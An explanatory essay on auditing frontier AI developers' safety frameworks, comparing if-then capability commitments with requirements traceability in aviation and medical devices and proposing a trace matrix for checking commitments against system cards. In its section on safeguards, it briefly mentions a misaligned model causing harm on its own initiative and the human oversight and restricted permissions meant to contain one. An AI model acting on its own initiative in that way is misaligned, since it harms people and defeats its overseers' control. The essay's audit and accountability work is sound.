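# Tracing frontier AI safety commitments to the evaluations meant to check them

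## Safety frameworks, evaluations and system cards

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms under other policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

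A framework consists largely of commitments, which are statements that the developer will do something, usually under stated conditions. Developers write them before anyone knows how capable the next model will be, so that they don't have to decide the rules in the week of a launch.

### From one company's policy to a summit pledge

METR proposed safety frameworks, initially called "responsible scaling policies", in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted the first one. Its running history of the policy dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarises the original commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed with a framework in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier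 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Each company had made its promise separately until the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May and added later signatories in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary and cover "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

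AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to assess whether a model had breached them. If a model reaches a threshold, they must follow processes they have set out beforehand. They undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. On accountability, they agreed to adhere to these commitments, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

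The definitions at the end include the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This is the source of the expectation that someone can check these commitments, though it doesn't specify who. Elsewhere in AGORA's copy, the companies promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing "their adherence to that framework".

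A company could honour the Seoul commitments even if an ordinary reader could not repeat its check, which limits what anyone can demand of the public record. But the company should still word its thresholds clearly enough for its own staff to tell when a model has crossed one.

Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six of these (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published no framework when METR compiled the list. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

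### The if-then form

The typical commitment is a conditional: if a model reaches capability X, safeguard Y must be in place before the developer goes further.

OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is a short example. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Meaningful" is relative to what the same novice could manage with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have strong protections against misuse in place before it releases such a model to outside users, as well as strong security around the model itself. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

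If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule. Someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever be able to help build a weapon loses nothing by agreeing on what to do if one can. But the commitment has no effect unless somebody tests for the condition and has specified which result would trigger the promised action.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. These three may still meet the Seoul text, which allows companies to define thresholds by estimated risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which they deploy a model. Nine frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve, including the three without capability thresholds, contained something about accountability.

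Not every sentence in a framework is a commitment, so anyone checking a developer's promises must first identify them. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

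### Thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires further safeguards or a halt. It is a proxy for what people care about, the chance of serious harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast it with a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much and which they consider more principled. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Developers have mostly used capability thresholds anyway, as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, acknowledges in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. This is probably because a company can readily test a model's capabilities, whereas the probability of a future attack depends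 on attackers, defenders and other factors outside any test of the model.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. OpenAI's biological evaluations, for example, cover five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea through acquiring and growing the material to releasing it. OpenAI runs its capability evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusing would make the model look less capable than it is. It still treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might later get the model to do.

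Capability thresholds describe what a model could enable in the real world, such as a novice making a weapon, but such tests measure only a proxy for this. OpenAI therefore sets "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached the capability in question. The general term for such a score is a test threshold. Passing one is not conclusive, so the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as trials by human experts, to judge whether the model has reached the capability threshold.

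Sometimes the evidence shows only that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model, and it tightened security around the model before it had a firm answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that after more testing the company designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

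A safeguard is any measure that makes the harm less likely once the capability exists. Some safeguards work against malicious users. The model refuses dangerous requests, monitoring catches people who get around the refusals, or the developer restricts access to trusted users. Other safeguards protect against a misaligned model, which might cause harm on its own initiative. Human oversight and restricted permissions provide much of this protection. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's other protections.

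Residual risk is, in Anthropic's phrase, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". The decision to release a model depends on it. A very capable model with strong safeguards may carry less residual risk than a weaker model with none, so checking whether a developer kept its promise requires testing the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities.

### What a reader sees when a model comes out

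A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report the model's evaluations and safeguards. It is usually the first place to look for evidence that the developer did what its framework requires.

At OpenAI that process begins when staff run the automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out the protections against each plausible route to severe harm and assesses the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides, with oversight from a board committee.

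For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for deploying. For models past the High threshold, it also promises information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this. The promise covers information about the results, but not the two internal reports in which OpenAI's staff connect a score to a threshold and a threshold to a set of safeguards. Those reports stay inside the company, so outsiders have to rely on the framework and the system card.

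The system card is no longer the only public record. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models together and gives the company's overall assessment of risk. OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI documents its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report" as well as in system cards. The evidence for a single commitment may therefore be in any of several documents, which have different dates and cover different models.

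### The current frameworks

Developers revise their safety frameworks so often that a commitment means little without the version it comes from. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, and the latest listed in METR's index, *Published company policies*, is version 3.4. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra. OpenAI (2026) published its second framework on 28 May.

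For the other developers, the table follows METR's December 2025 inventory, and some of those rows are probably out of date. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among the developers that published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

| Developer | Framework | Version and date |
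|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, as of December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | As of December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | As of December 2025 |
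| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As of December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | As of December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | As of December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | As of December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | As of December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | As of December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | As of December 2025 |

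Some laws now require companies to follow their own frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that breaks a commitment in its framework can also be breaking the law.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has broken a safety commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would still score only 54%. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority. A low overall score does not show which commitments in a framework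 fail, or where. Finding that out requires checking whether a reader can trace each commitment to a test, the test to a threshold, and the threshold to someone accountable for what happens next.

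## How requirements traceability works in safety-critical engineering

Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and cars do this kind of check with a method called requirements traceability. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do. Tracing a requirement means recording where it came from, which part of the design fulfils it and which test checks it, so that someone outside the project can follow the connections later.

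*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein, 1994) gave the field its usual definition of traceability, "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. That life begins before anyone writes the requirement down, and it continues after the product is in use, because teams keep revising what they want the product to do.

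Gotel and Finkelstein divided a requirement's life at the point where it enters the requirements specification, the document that engineers build from. Engineers can trace a requirement back from the specification to its origin, such as a regulation, an accident report or a customer's request, or forward to the design, code and tests. If a specification requires an alarm to sound within 60 seconds, a programmer can follow the forward links to the code that sounds it, but needs the backward links to learn why someone chose 60 seconds over 90 and who might be at risk if the number changed.

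Their study used focus groups and a survey. According to Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023), in *Why don't we trace?*, the study attributed poor traceability to limited tools and to weak collaboration between the people who provide the information and the people who use it. Practitioners also struggled to find the sources of requirements, especially when the users worked in several teams. Small teams with clearly separated responsibilities had less trouble. A team can often rebuild a missing forward link because the code and tests still exist, but the reason for a requirement may be permanently lost once the person who knew it has left.

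### Forward and backward tracing

A trace link connects two items, such as a requirement and a test. Teams usually keep their links in a trace matrix, a table with one row per requirement and one column for each kind of item. NASA's software engineering handbook describes a matrix that teams fill in from left to right as the project advances, with each new column extending the forward trace to the next set of products. Engineers trace backward by reading from right to left, for example from a piece of low-level design to the high-level design and then to the requirement. When a test fails, the test engineer can use the backward trace to check whether the fault began with an unclear or incomplete requirement.

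A requirement with an empty test cell is untested, so nobody knows whether the product meets it. A test that no requirement calls for is an orphan test. It may be a harmless leftover from an earlier project, or an engineer may have added it after seeing a danger that nobody had written down. NASA's handbook also warns that extra requirements can lead to unnecessary features, which make the software more complex and add places where it can fail.

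### An infusion pump alarm

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tube is blocked, the patient stops receiving the drug, so the pump has a sensor that detects the rising pressure and triggers an alarm. Here is a small trace matrix for such a pump, with invented figures.

| Hazard | Requirement | Test | Pass criterion | Result | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
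| H1: a blocked tube stops the drug and nobody notices | R1: an alarm sounds within 60 seconds of a blockage | T1: clamp the tube 20 times at a flow of 100 ml per hour | Alarm within 60 seconds every time | 20 of 20, slowest 41 seconds | Test lead, 3 March |
| H2: air in the tube reaches the vein | R2: the pump stops when it detects a bubble above the size limit | T2: inject 20 bubbles just above the limit | Pump stops every time | 19 of 20 | Refused, 5 March |
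| H3: a nurse silences the alarm and forgets it | R3: a silenced alarm sounds again after two minutes | | | | |
| | | T4: read the screen in bright sunlight | Readable at one metre | Pass | Test lead, 6 March |

Every row should look like the one for R1. The requirement comes from a hazard, so a reader can see what it is for. The team fixed the pass criterion before the test, so no one could decide afterwards that 70 seconds was close enough. The sign-off gives the date and the role of the person who accepted the result.

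The row for R2 is also complete, even though the pump failed, because someone ran the check and the test lead rejected the result. R3 is worse for traceability because it is a sensible requirement that nobody has tested. T4 is an orphan test. Perhaps ambulance crews use the pump outdoors and somebody forgot to add the requirement, in which case the fix is to write it.

Suppose the manufacturer tightens R1 from 60 seconds to 30. The pump's slowest alarm took 41 seconds, so the March result fails the new limit, but the table still records it as a pass. Engineers therefore treat every link downstream of a changed requirement as suspect until someone has rechecked it. They do the same when the product changes. If the manufacturer switches to a different pressure sensor, the March result was measured on a pump it no longer makes. This is why a matrix needs a baseline, the dated version of each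 document and product that the links refer to.

*Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), the report of a seminar for researchers and industrial engineers, describes tools that flag a traceability link as suspect whenever the item at either end changes. A person still has to decide whether the link holds. Markus Borg told the seminar about a more ambitious tool, which suggests the documents and other items that a change is likely to affect. Borg's team tested it on 12 years of issue reports from an automation company, and its top ten suggestions contained about 40% of the items that the changes actually affected. That gives an engineer a useful start, but someone still has to find the remaining items by other means.

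Manufacturers sometimes skip rechecks. The trade magazine 24x7 describes some that released device changes without updating their design controls, which left their risk assessments out of date. It also reports alarm failures, and argues that stronger links between requirements and design could have prevented all of these failures. That claim is probably too strong, because a link only prompts someone to look.

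### What regulators ask for

According to Cleland-Huang and colleagues, regulators want trace links partly as indirect evidence that the manufacturer followed a sound process. They also want them as direct evidence that the manufacturer looked for specific hazards and designed the product to deal with them.

DO-178C, the main software standard in aviation, grades software by how serious the consequences of a failure would be. *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level and to produce all the data that demonstrate it. *Live traceability for airborne systems development*, a page from Jama Software, which sells traceability tools, lists the links the standard requires. Developers must trace system requirements to high-level software requirements, which state what the software has to do.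 They must trace each high-level requirement to test cases, the software's architecture and low-level requirements, and each low-level requirement to test cases and source code. These links let a reviewer check which requirement a piece of code serves. If it serves none, either the code should not be there or the specification is incomplete.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, says the "traceability analysis" in a submission connects design requirements, design specifications, tests and the manufacturer's measures against identified risks. A sample matrix in *SaMD software documentation*, a guide from Greenlight Guru, another software vendor, has columns for user need, software requirement, design specification, hazard and test. Its cells contain only reference numbers, so a reviewer has to open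 the test report to learn whether the device passed.

Much of what the FDA asks for is advice. In its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), "should" marks a recommendation, not a legal duty. The binding rules are in the agency's quality regulation, which, as the FDA notes at the front of the guidance, incorporates clause 7.3 of ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. That clause, on design and development, requires manufacturers to document how they trace design outputs back to design inputs.

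ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires developers to trace each safety requirement to its source, to the requirements they derive from it, and to the plan for verifying it.

### How an assessor uses the matrix

An assessor seldom has time to repeat the manufacturer's tests, so they use the matrix mainly to decide where to look. Paul Jones, who reviewed device software at the FDA, says in *Three steps for traceability in medical device software development quality and compliance* (2023) that the aim is to find enough evidence to justify the manufacturer's claim that the device works safely, effectively and as intended.

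In the pump example, an assessor would first notice the empty cells beside R3 and ask for the missing test. The assessor would also ask what the manufacturer changed after the failure under R2 and whether it ran the test again. Next, the assessor would pick a row that looks fine, such as R1, and open its report to check that the test matches the requirement and that the pump tested is the version on sale. The assessor can also trace tests back to hazards to see whether they cover the dangers that matter or only the ones that are easy to test.

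Traceability works only if the links are detailed enough. Shiva Nejati, who studied the certification of software for ships and offshore facilities, told the seminar that links between safety requirements and design often lack the detail that certifiers need for a systematic inspection. Suppliers have to fill the gaps afterwards, which is expensive and may still not satisfy the certifier.

Manufacturers of infusion pumps and pacemakers may also have to supply an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to a claim such as "this pump is acceptably safe". The trace links supply the evidence for each step. Sanjai Rayadurgam, one of the seminar's organisers, observed that questions about where evidence came from tend to be hard to answer and are also the most useful for building a good argument. That fits what Gotel and Finkelstein found about lost origins two decades earlier.

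### What the studies found

Companies produce poor traceability matrices even when they know a regulator will read them. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined the traceability information in ten submissions to the FDA and found nine widespread problems that affected regulators' ability to evaluate safety promptly. Cleland-Huang and colleagues add that every manufacturer had made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidelines, yet almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Whole paths were missing, some links were redundant, and others joined items at an unhelpful level of detail. It was often very difficult to understand why a given link existed.

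Ten submissions is a small sample, and FDA has since replaced the guidance the manufacturers were following. But the problem extends beyond medical devices. Patrick Rempel and colleagues checked seven software projects from the automotive, aviation, medical and space industries against a representative guideline for each industry, including ISO 26262 and DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and found similar faults.

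For a long time nobody had tested whether trace links help developers. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?*, ran a controlled experiment with 71 people. The participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects that other people had written, with trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the experiment would measure problem-solving rather than programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. At an earlier stage, with 52 participants, the gains had been 21% and 60%, so the effect looks fairly stable.

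The experiment is good evidence that links help people change unfamiliar software, probably because they show where to look. Assessors also have to navigate a system that somebody else built, so links may well help them too, but the experiment did not test assessors. The 24% also leaves out the time it takes to create the links.

Rempel and Mäder studied the components of medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing links supported particular development activities and compared this with the number of defects. Mäder reported to the seminar that traceability had a significant effect on the defect rate. The study is observational, and developers who keep their links complete may also be more careful in other ways, so it's hard to know how many defects a team would avoid by only adding links.

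*When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes an effort to identify and fix a quality problem at an industrial partner in Sweden. The work was held up because the company lacked simple links between requirements and test cases, the same link that is missing for R3.

### Cost, stale links and matrices made for the regulator

Many teams neglect traceability links despite their usefulness, and the usual explanation is cost. Ruiz and colleagues surveyed 55 practitioners and interviewed 14, eight of whom had also taken the survey. The respondents saw cost as an obstacle to better traceability but still believed the benefits outweighed it. Most of the work was manual, and they did not expect automation to replace people.

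The developer who records a link also tends to get little from it, while the assessor, or a colleague who changes the software three years later, gets a lot. Arkley and Riddle, who surveyed nine software projects in 2005, called this lack of direct, tangible reward the "traceability benefit problem". In the late 1990s, Ramesh had found a similar divide between organisations. Some used traceability as an important part of development, while others kept simple links because they were told to, and their managers considered it a necessary evil.

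Trace links also go out of date. Mona Rahimi told the seminar that as software evolves, they tend to degrade "into a tangle of inaccurate and untrusted links", particularly the links to source code, because developers keep changing the code without updating the links. A stale link can do more harm than an empty cell because a reviewer is less likely to question it.

Practitioners told Cleland-Huang that companies frequently add traceability as an afterthought, mainly for compliance. Someone completing a matrix the week before a submission will look for an existing test that could plausibly go in each empty cell, and the finished matrix can look just like one that guided the work. Dates are one of the few ways to tell them apart. If the team recorded the link from R1 to T1 after it had the test result, it may have chosen the pass criterion to fit that result.

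Cleland-Huang partly blames regulators. Certifiers tend to ask for links between almost every pair of document types and give weak reasons for each. Manufacturers deliver only some of the links, certifiers accept this, and the next manufacturer learns that it can deliver less than the rules prescribe. Cleland-Huang suggests concentrating on the links between hazards, safety claims and the evidence for those claims. This seems sensible because a shorter list of links with clear purposes is easier to maintain and enforce.

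Even a complete, current and accurate matrix does not show that the tests are adequate. T1, for example, passed 20 times out of 20 at a flow of 100 ml per hour. The pump detects a blockage from the rise in pressure as fluid builds up behind it. A newborn baby might receive a drug at 1 ml per hour, and at that rate the pressure would take roughly a hundred times as long to build. An alarm that took 41 seconds in the test would take more than an hour. R1 contains no exception for slow flows, so the pump violates it even though every cell in the row is full. Only someone who understands pumps would spot this, by reading the test and thinking about what it leaves out.

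### When one company fills every role

Some self-checking is normal in regulated industries. Manufacturers write many of their own requirements and run most of their own tests, but they don't usually write the standard or give the final approval.

The FAA may choose to stay out of the certification liaison process, in which an applicant and the agency agree on how the applicant will show compliance. The applicant can then consider the objectives of that process satisfied once it has produced the specified data. It still has to meet the other objectives for its software level, which it did not write. For the most critical software, DO-178C also requires that certain checks be done by someone other than the person who produced the work. The checker can work for the same company, so this protects against mistakes that person would overlook more than against pressure from management.

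When a single company writes the requirement, runs the test and approves the result, as AI developers largely do under their own safety frameworks, nobody outside the company can insist that the matrix include a particular row. A regulator who had seen patients harmed by forgotten alarms could make the pump manufacturer address H3. Without a regulator, the manufacturer could delete H3 and R3, and its matrix would look better because it had one fewer gap.

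The company can also change a requirement to fit the test result. If the slowest alarm had taken 75 seconds, the company could have raised the limit in R1 to 90. There might be a sound medical reason for that, but an outsider would need to see the earlier version of the requirement and the reason for the change to judge it. The sign-off is also weaker evidence because the person who gives it works for the company that wants to sell the pump. A company can reduce this problem by giving the decision to someone outside the product team who has the authority to refuse, and by recording refusals, as the pump's test lead did for R2. An outsider would still need to see those records and the dated versions of the requirements to know whether this had worked.

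## Building a trace matrix for a safety framework

An outsider can build the same kind of matrix for an AI developer's safety framework using only public documents. Each row holds one commitment. The columns hold the test that checks it, the test threshold, the action that must follow if a model crosses the threshold, and the responsible party. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a commitment and what counts as a link. Auditors should write down rules for both before they open a system card, or they will be tempted to bend them to fit what the developer published.

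### Fixing the baseline

The audit starts with one dated version of the framework, one model, and the system card and other reports the developer published about that model. The right version is normally the one in force on the day the model was released.

The version of the framework used in an audit can decide the result. The nonprofit SaferAI notes in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. An audit against the draft would report a crossed threshold, but the final version has no threshold to compare those scores with.

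It is also easy to use the wrong version of a framework. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, reports that a research dossier prepared for the project dated OpenAI's framework five months too late and relied on version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework when version 3.1 was current.

### Splitting the text into commitments

A framework can contain several promises in one sentence and none on a whole page. A workable rule is to define a commitment as one actor doing one thing under one condition. A developer's promise to test for biological and cyber capabilities then takes two rows in the matrix, because the developer could test for one and skip the other.

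In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived 30 yes-or-no indicators from eight promises that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They took the wording of each indicator directly from the original text. One promise about research on societal risks became four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children.

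For each commitment, the auditor records the trigger, the actor, the action, the deadline and the strength of the verb. For example, one passage on cyberattacks in the August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, contains two commitments with the same trigger.

| Field | First commitment | Second commitment |
|---|---|---|
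| Trigger | The model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours | The same |
| Actor | The developer | The developer |
| Action | Protect the model's weights against theft by most malicious attackers | Check the identity of customers who want to use the model's advanced cyber abilities |
| Deadline | Before developing such a model | Before releasing such a model to outside users |
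| Verb strength | Required | Required |

The deadline in the first column causes a problem that is easy to miss in the running text, because nobody can test a model before developing it. The developer therefore needs a forecast, or tests on earlier versions of the model. In its November version, METR has the developer run lighter tests during training, including each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles. Both columns are also vague about who must act, since "the developer" could mean anyone in the company. The auditor would have to look elsewhere in the framework for a named person or body.

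The matrix needs a field for verb strength because frameworks mix firm promises with optional ones. "Will" and "must" are firm. A company that says it "may" act can do nothing, and one that promises to act "as appropriate" can decide when the promise applies. SaferAI found that most companies used phrases like these for significant actions such as pausing development. An auditor should still give such a statement a row, and can link it to a test and a threshold if they exist. But the action link can be partial at best, because a company that says it "may" pause keeps its promise whether or not it pauses.

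The matrix should exclude some text, such as descriptions of the risk and recommendations to the rest of the industry. The auditor should decide what to exclude and publish the list of commitments before looking for any links.

### Searching for the links

The auditor then searches the system card for a test that measures the trigger, and copies the passage with its page number so that others can check the match. The names in the two documents may differ, so the auditor must judge the match by what the test measures. For the METR specimen, a timed set of hacking challenges would be a good match. A multiple-choice exam on computer security would be a partial match, because a model could answer correctly and still be unable to carry out an attack.

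Next, the auditor should look for the score that would have counted as a pass or a fail, and some sign that the developer chose it before seeing the result. The required action and the responsible party will usually be in the framework. The auditor should also work backward, listing every evaluation in the system card and marking those that match no commitment as orphan tests.

An auditor can check some commitments without testing the model. If a company promises a risk report every six months, the auditor compares the publication dates against a six-month threshold. These commitments belong in the matrix, but the auditor should mark their rows so that readers can see the results with and without them. They are easy to satisfy, so a framework with many of them could look much better tested than it is.

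Each link then gets one of four grades:

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Present | A public document contains the item, and a reader can connect it to the commitment without guessing |
| Partial | The item covers only part of the commitment, or the connection is a guess |
| Absent | A search of the baseline documents finds nothing |
| Not public | The developer states that the item exists but withholds it |

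The last two grades, "not public" and "absent", are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no sufficient public evidence, and acknowledged that a company might have kept a promise without publishing anything about it. The two grades are worth separating because they call for different responses. A company can respond to a grade of "not public" by showing the document to an auditor with inside access, whereas "absent" may mean that no document exists.

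Samadi proposes partial credit for redacted material if the developer explains what it withheld and why. That is reasonable when judging how well a document is written, but in a trace matrix it would let a company raise its score by asserting that the missing items exist. It's better to count items marked "not public" as missing from the public chain and report their number separately.

### Two readers

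Two people should grade the same list of commitments without seeing each other's grades. They should then publish how often they agreed, before they discuss the differences and settle on final grades.

In the White House study, two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and described this as substantial agreement. That is a little generous, because with only two possible scores, two people guessing would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. If both scorers awarded a point in about 53% of cases, which was the average final score, kappa is about 0.51, which researchers usually call moderate.

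Wang and colleagues identified ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. If two careful readers can't agree on whether a company has kept a promise, the promise is probably too vague to enforce, and the audit should list the rows where readers disagreed.

Readers with legal training also disagree. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), three law students, graduates or lawyers judged each of 120 short extracts from technical documentation against a single article of the EU AI Act. Their agreement, on a similar scale that corrects for chance, was 0.651, which the researchers considered too low for strong conclusions. One extract received scores of 1, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale. Much of the variation came from two readers, one habitually strict and the other lenient, and agreement rose to 0.786 without them. One such reader can easily skew an audit that has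 only two, so the audit should also publish each reader's totals separately.

### Average coverage and complete chains

Two numbers summarise the finished matrix. Average link coverage is the number of links graded "present" divided by the number of possible links, which is four per commitment. Complete-chain coverage is the fraction of commitments with all four links present.

Here is an invented framework with 20 commitments:

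| Link | Commitments that have it | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 14 | 70% |
| Test threshold | 9 | 45% |
| Required action | 12 | 60% |
| Responsible party | 11 | 55% |
| All four | 5 | 25% |

Average link coverage is (14 + 9 + 12 + 11) ÷ (20 × 4) = 46 ÷ 80, or 57.5%. Complete-chain coverage is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%.

The average alone reveals little about how many promises an outsider could hold the company to. With exactly the same totals for the four links, the number of complete chains could be anything from zero to nine. It can't be more than nine because only nine commitments have a threshold. It could be zero if the gaps were spread so that every commitment lacked something. The average would be 57.5% in every case. (If the links fell at random, about two chains would be complete, so the five here suggest that this company handles a few of its commitments thoroughly and neglects the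 rest.)

Complete chains matter because a company can often avoid accountability when one link is missing. Suppose a commitment has a test, an action and a responsible party but no threshold. The company can run the test, get a worrying score and decide that it isn't high enough to require action, and nobody can show that the company broke its promise. If only the responsible party is missing, an outsider can tell that the company should have acted but not whose job it was. The average counts both commitments as three-quarters complete.

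The average is still worth keeping because it shows partial progress. If a company added thresholds to six commitments without completing any of those chains, it would have made real progress, but only the average would reflect it. The average also shows where to start, which in the example is the thresholds, the weakest column.

Vague commitments have to stay in the denominator of both measures, even though nobody can test a promise to take "appropriate" steps. Suppose the six commitments without a test in the example are all this vague and have no other links either. Removing them leaves 14 commitments and the same 46 links, so average coverage rises to 46 ÷ 56, or 82%, and complete-chain coverage rises to 5 ÷ 14, or 36%, though the company has improved nothing. Under that rule, a company could also raise its scores by making untested promises vague enough to be excluded.

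Wang and colleagues ran into a related problem with promises that don't apply. Fourteen of their 16 companies scored 100% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did averaged 83.9%. Even if a commitment's trigger has never occurred, the auditor should check whether the test, threshold, action and party are in place, because the commitment was written in advance to prepare for that trigger.

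"Partial" grades are a judgement call, so the simplest treatment is to give a range, with a low figure that counts only links graded "present" and a high figure that also counts partial links. Both figures give every commitment the same weight, so a promise to halt development counts no more than a promise to update a web page. Weights would fix this but require more judgement. Publishing the matrix itself is probably better, because readers can then pick out the rows they care about.

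### What earlier assessments leave out

The closest precedents each cover part of this chain. In the most detailed one, SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Overall results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI second at 33%. G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

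The detailed scores show which parts of a framework are hard to write and which ones companies have neglected. A framework combining the best existing practices would score 75% on governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The median company scored 20%, so companies could close much of that gap by copying each other. The same combined framework would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. SaferAI assessed frameworks from 2025 and has since updated its ratings, so individual scores may have changed.

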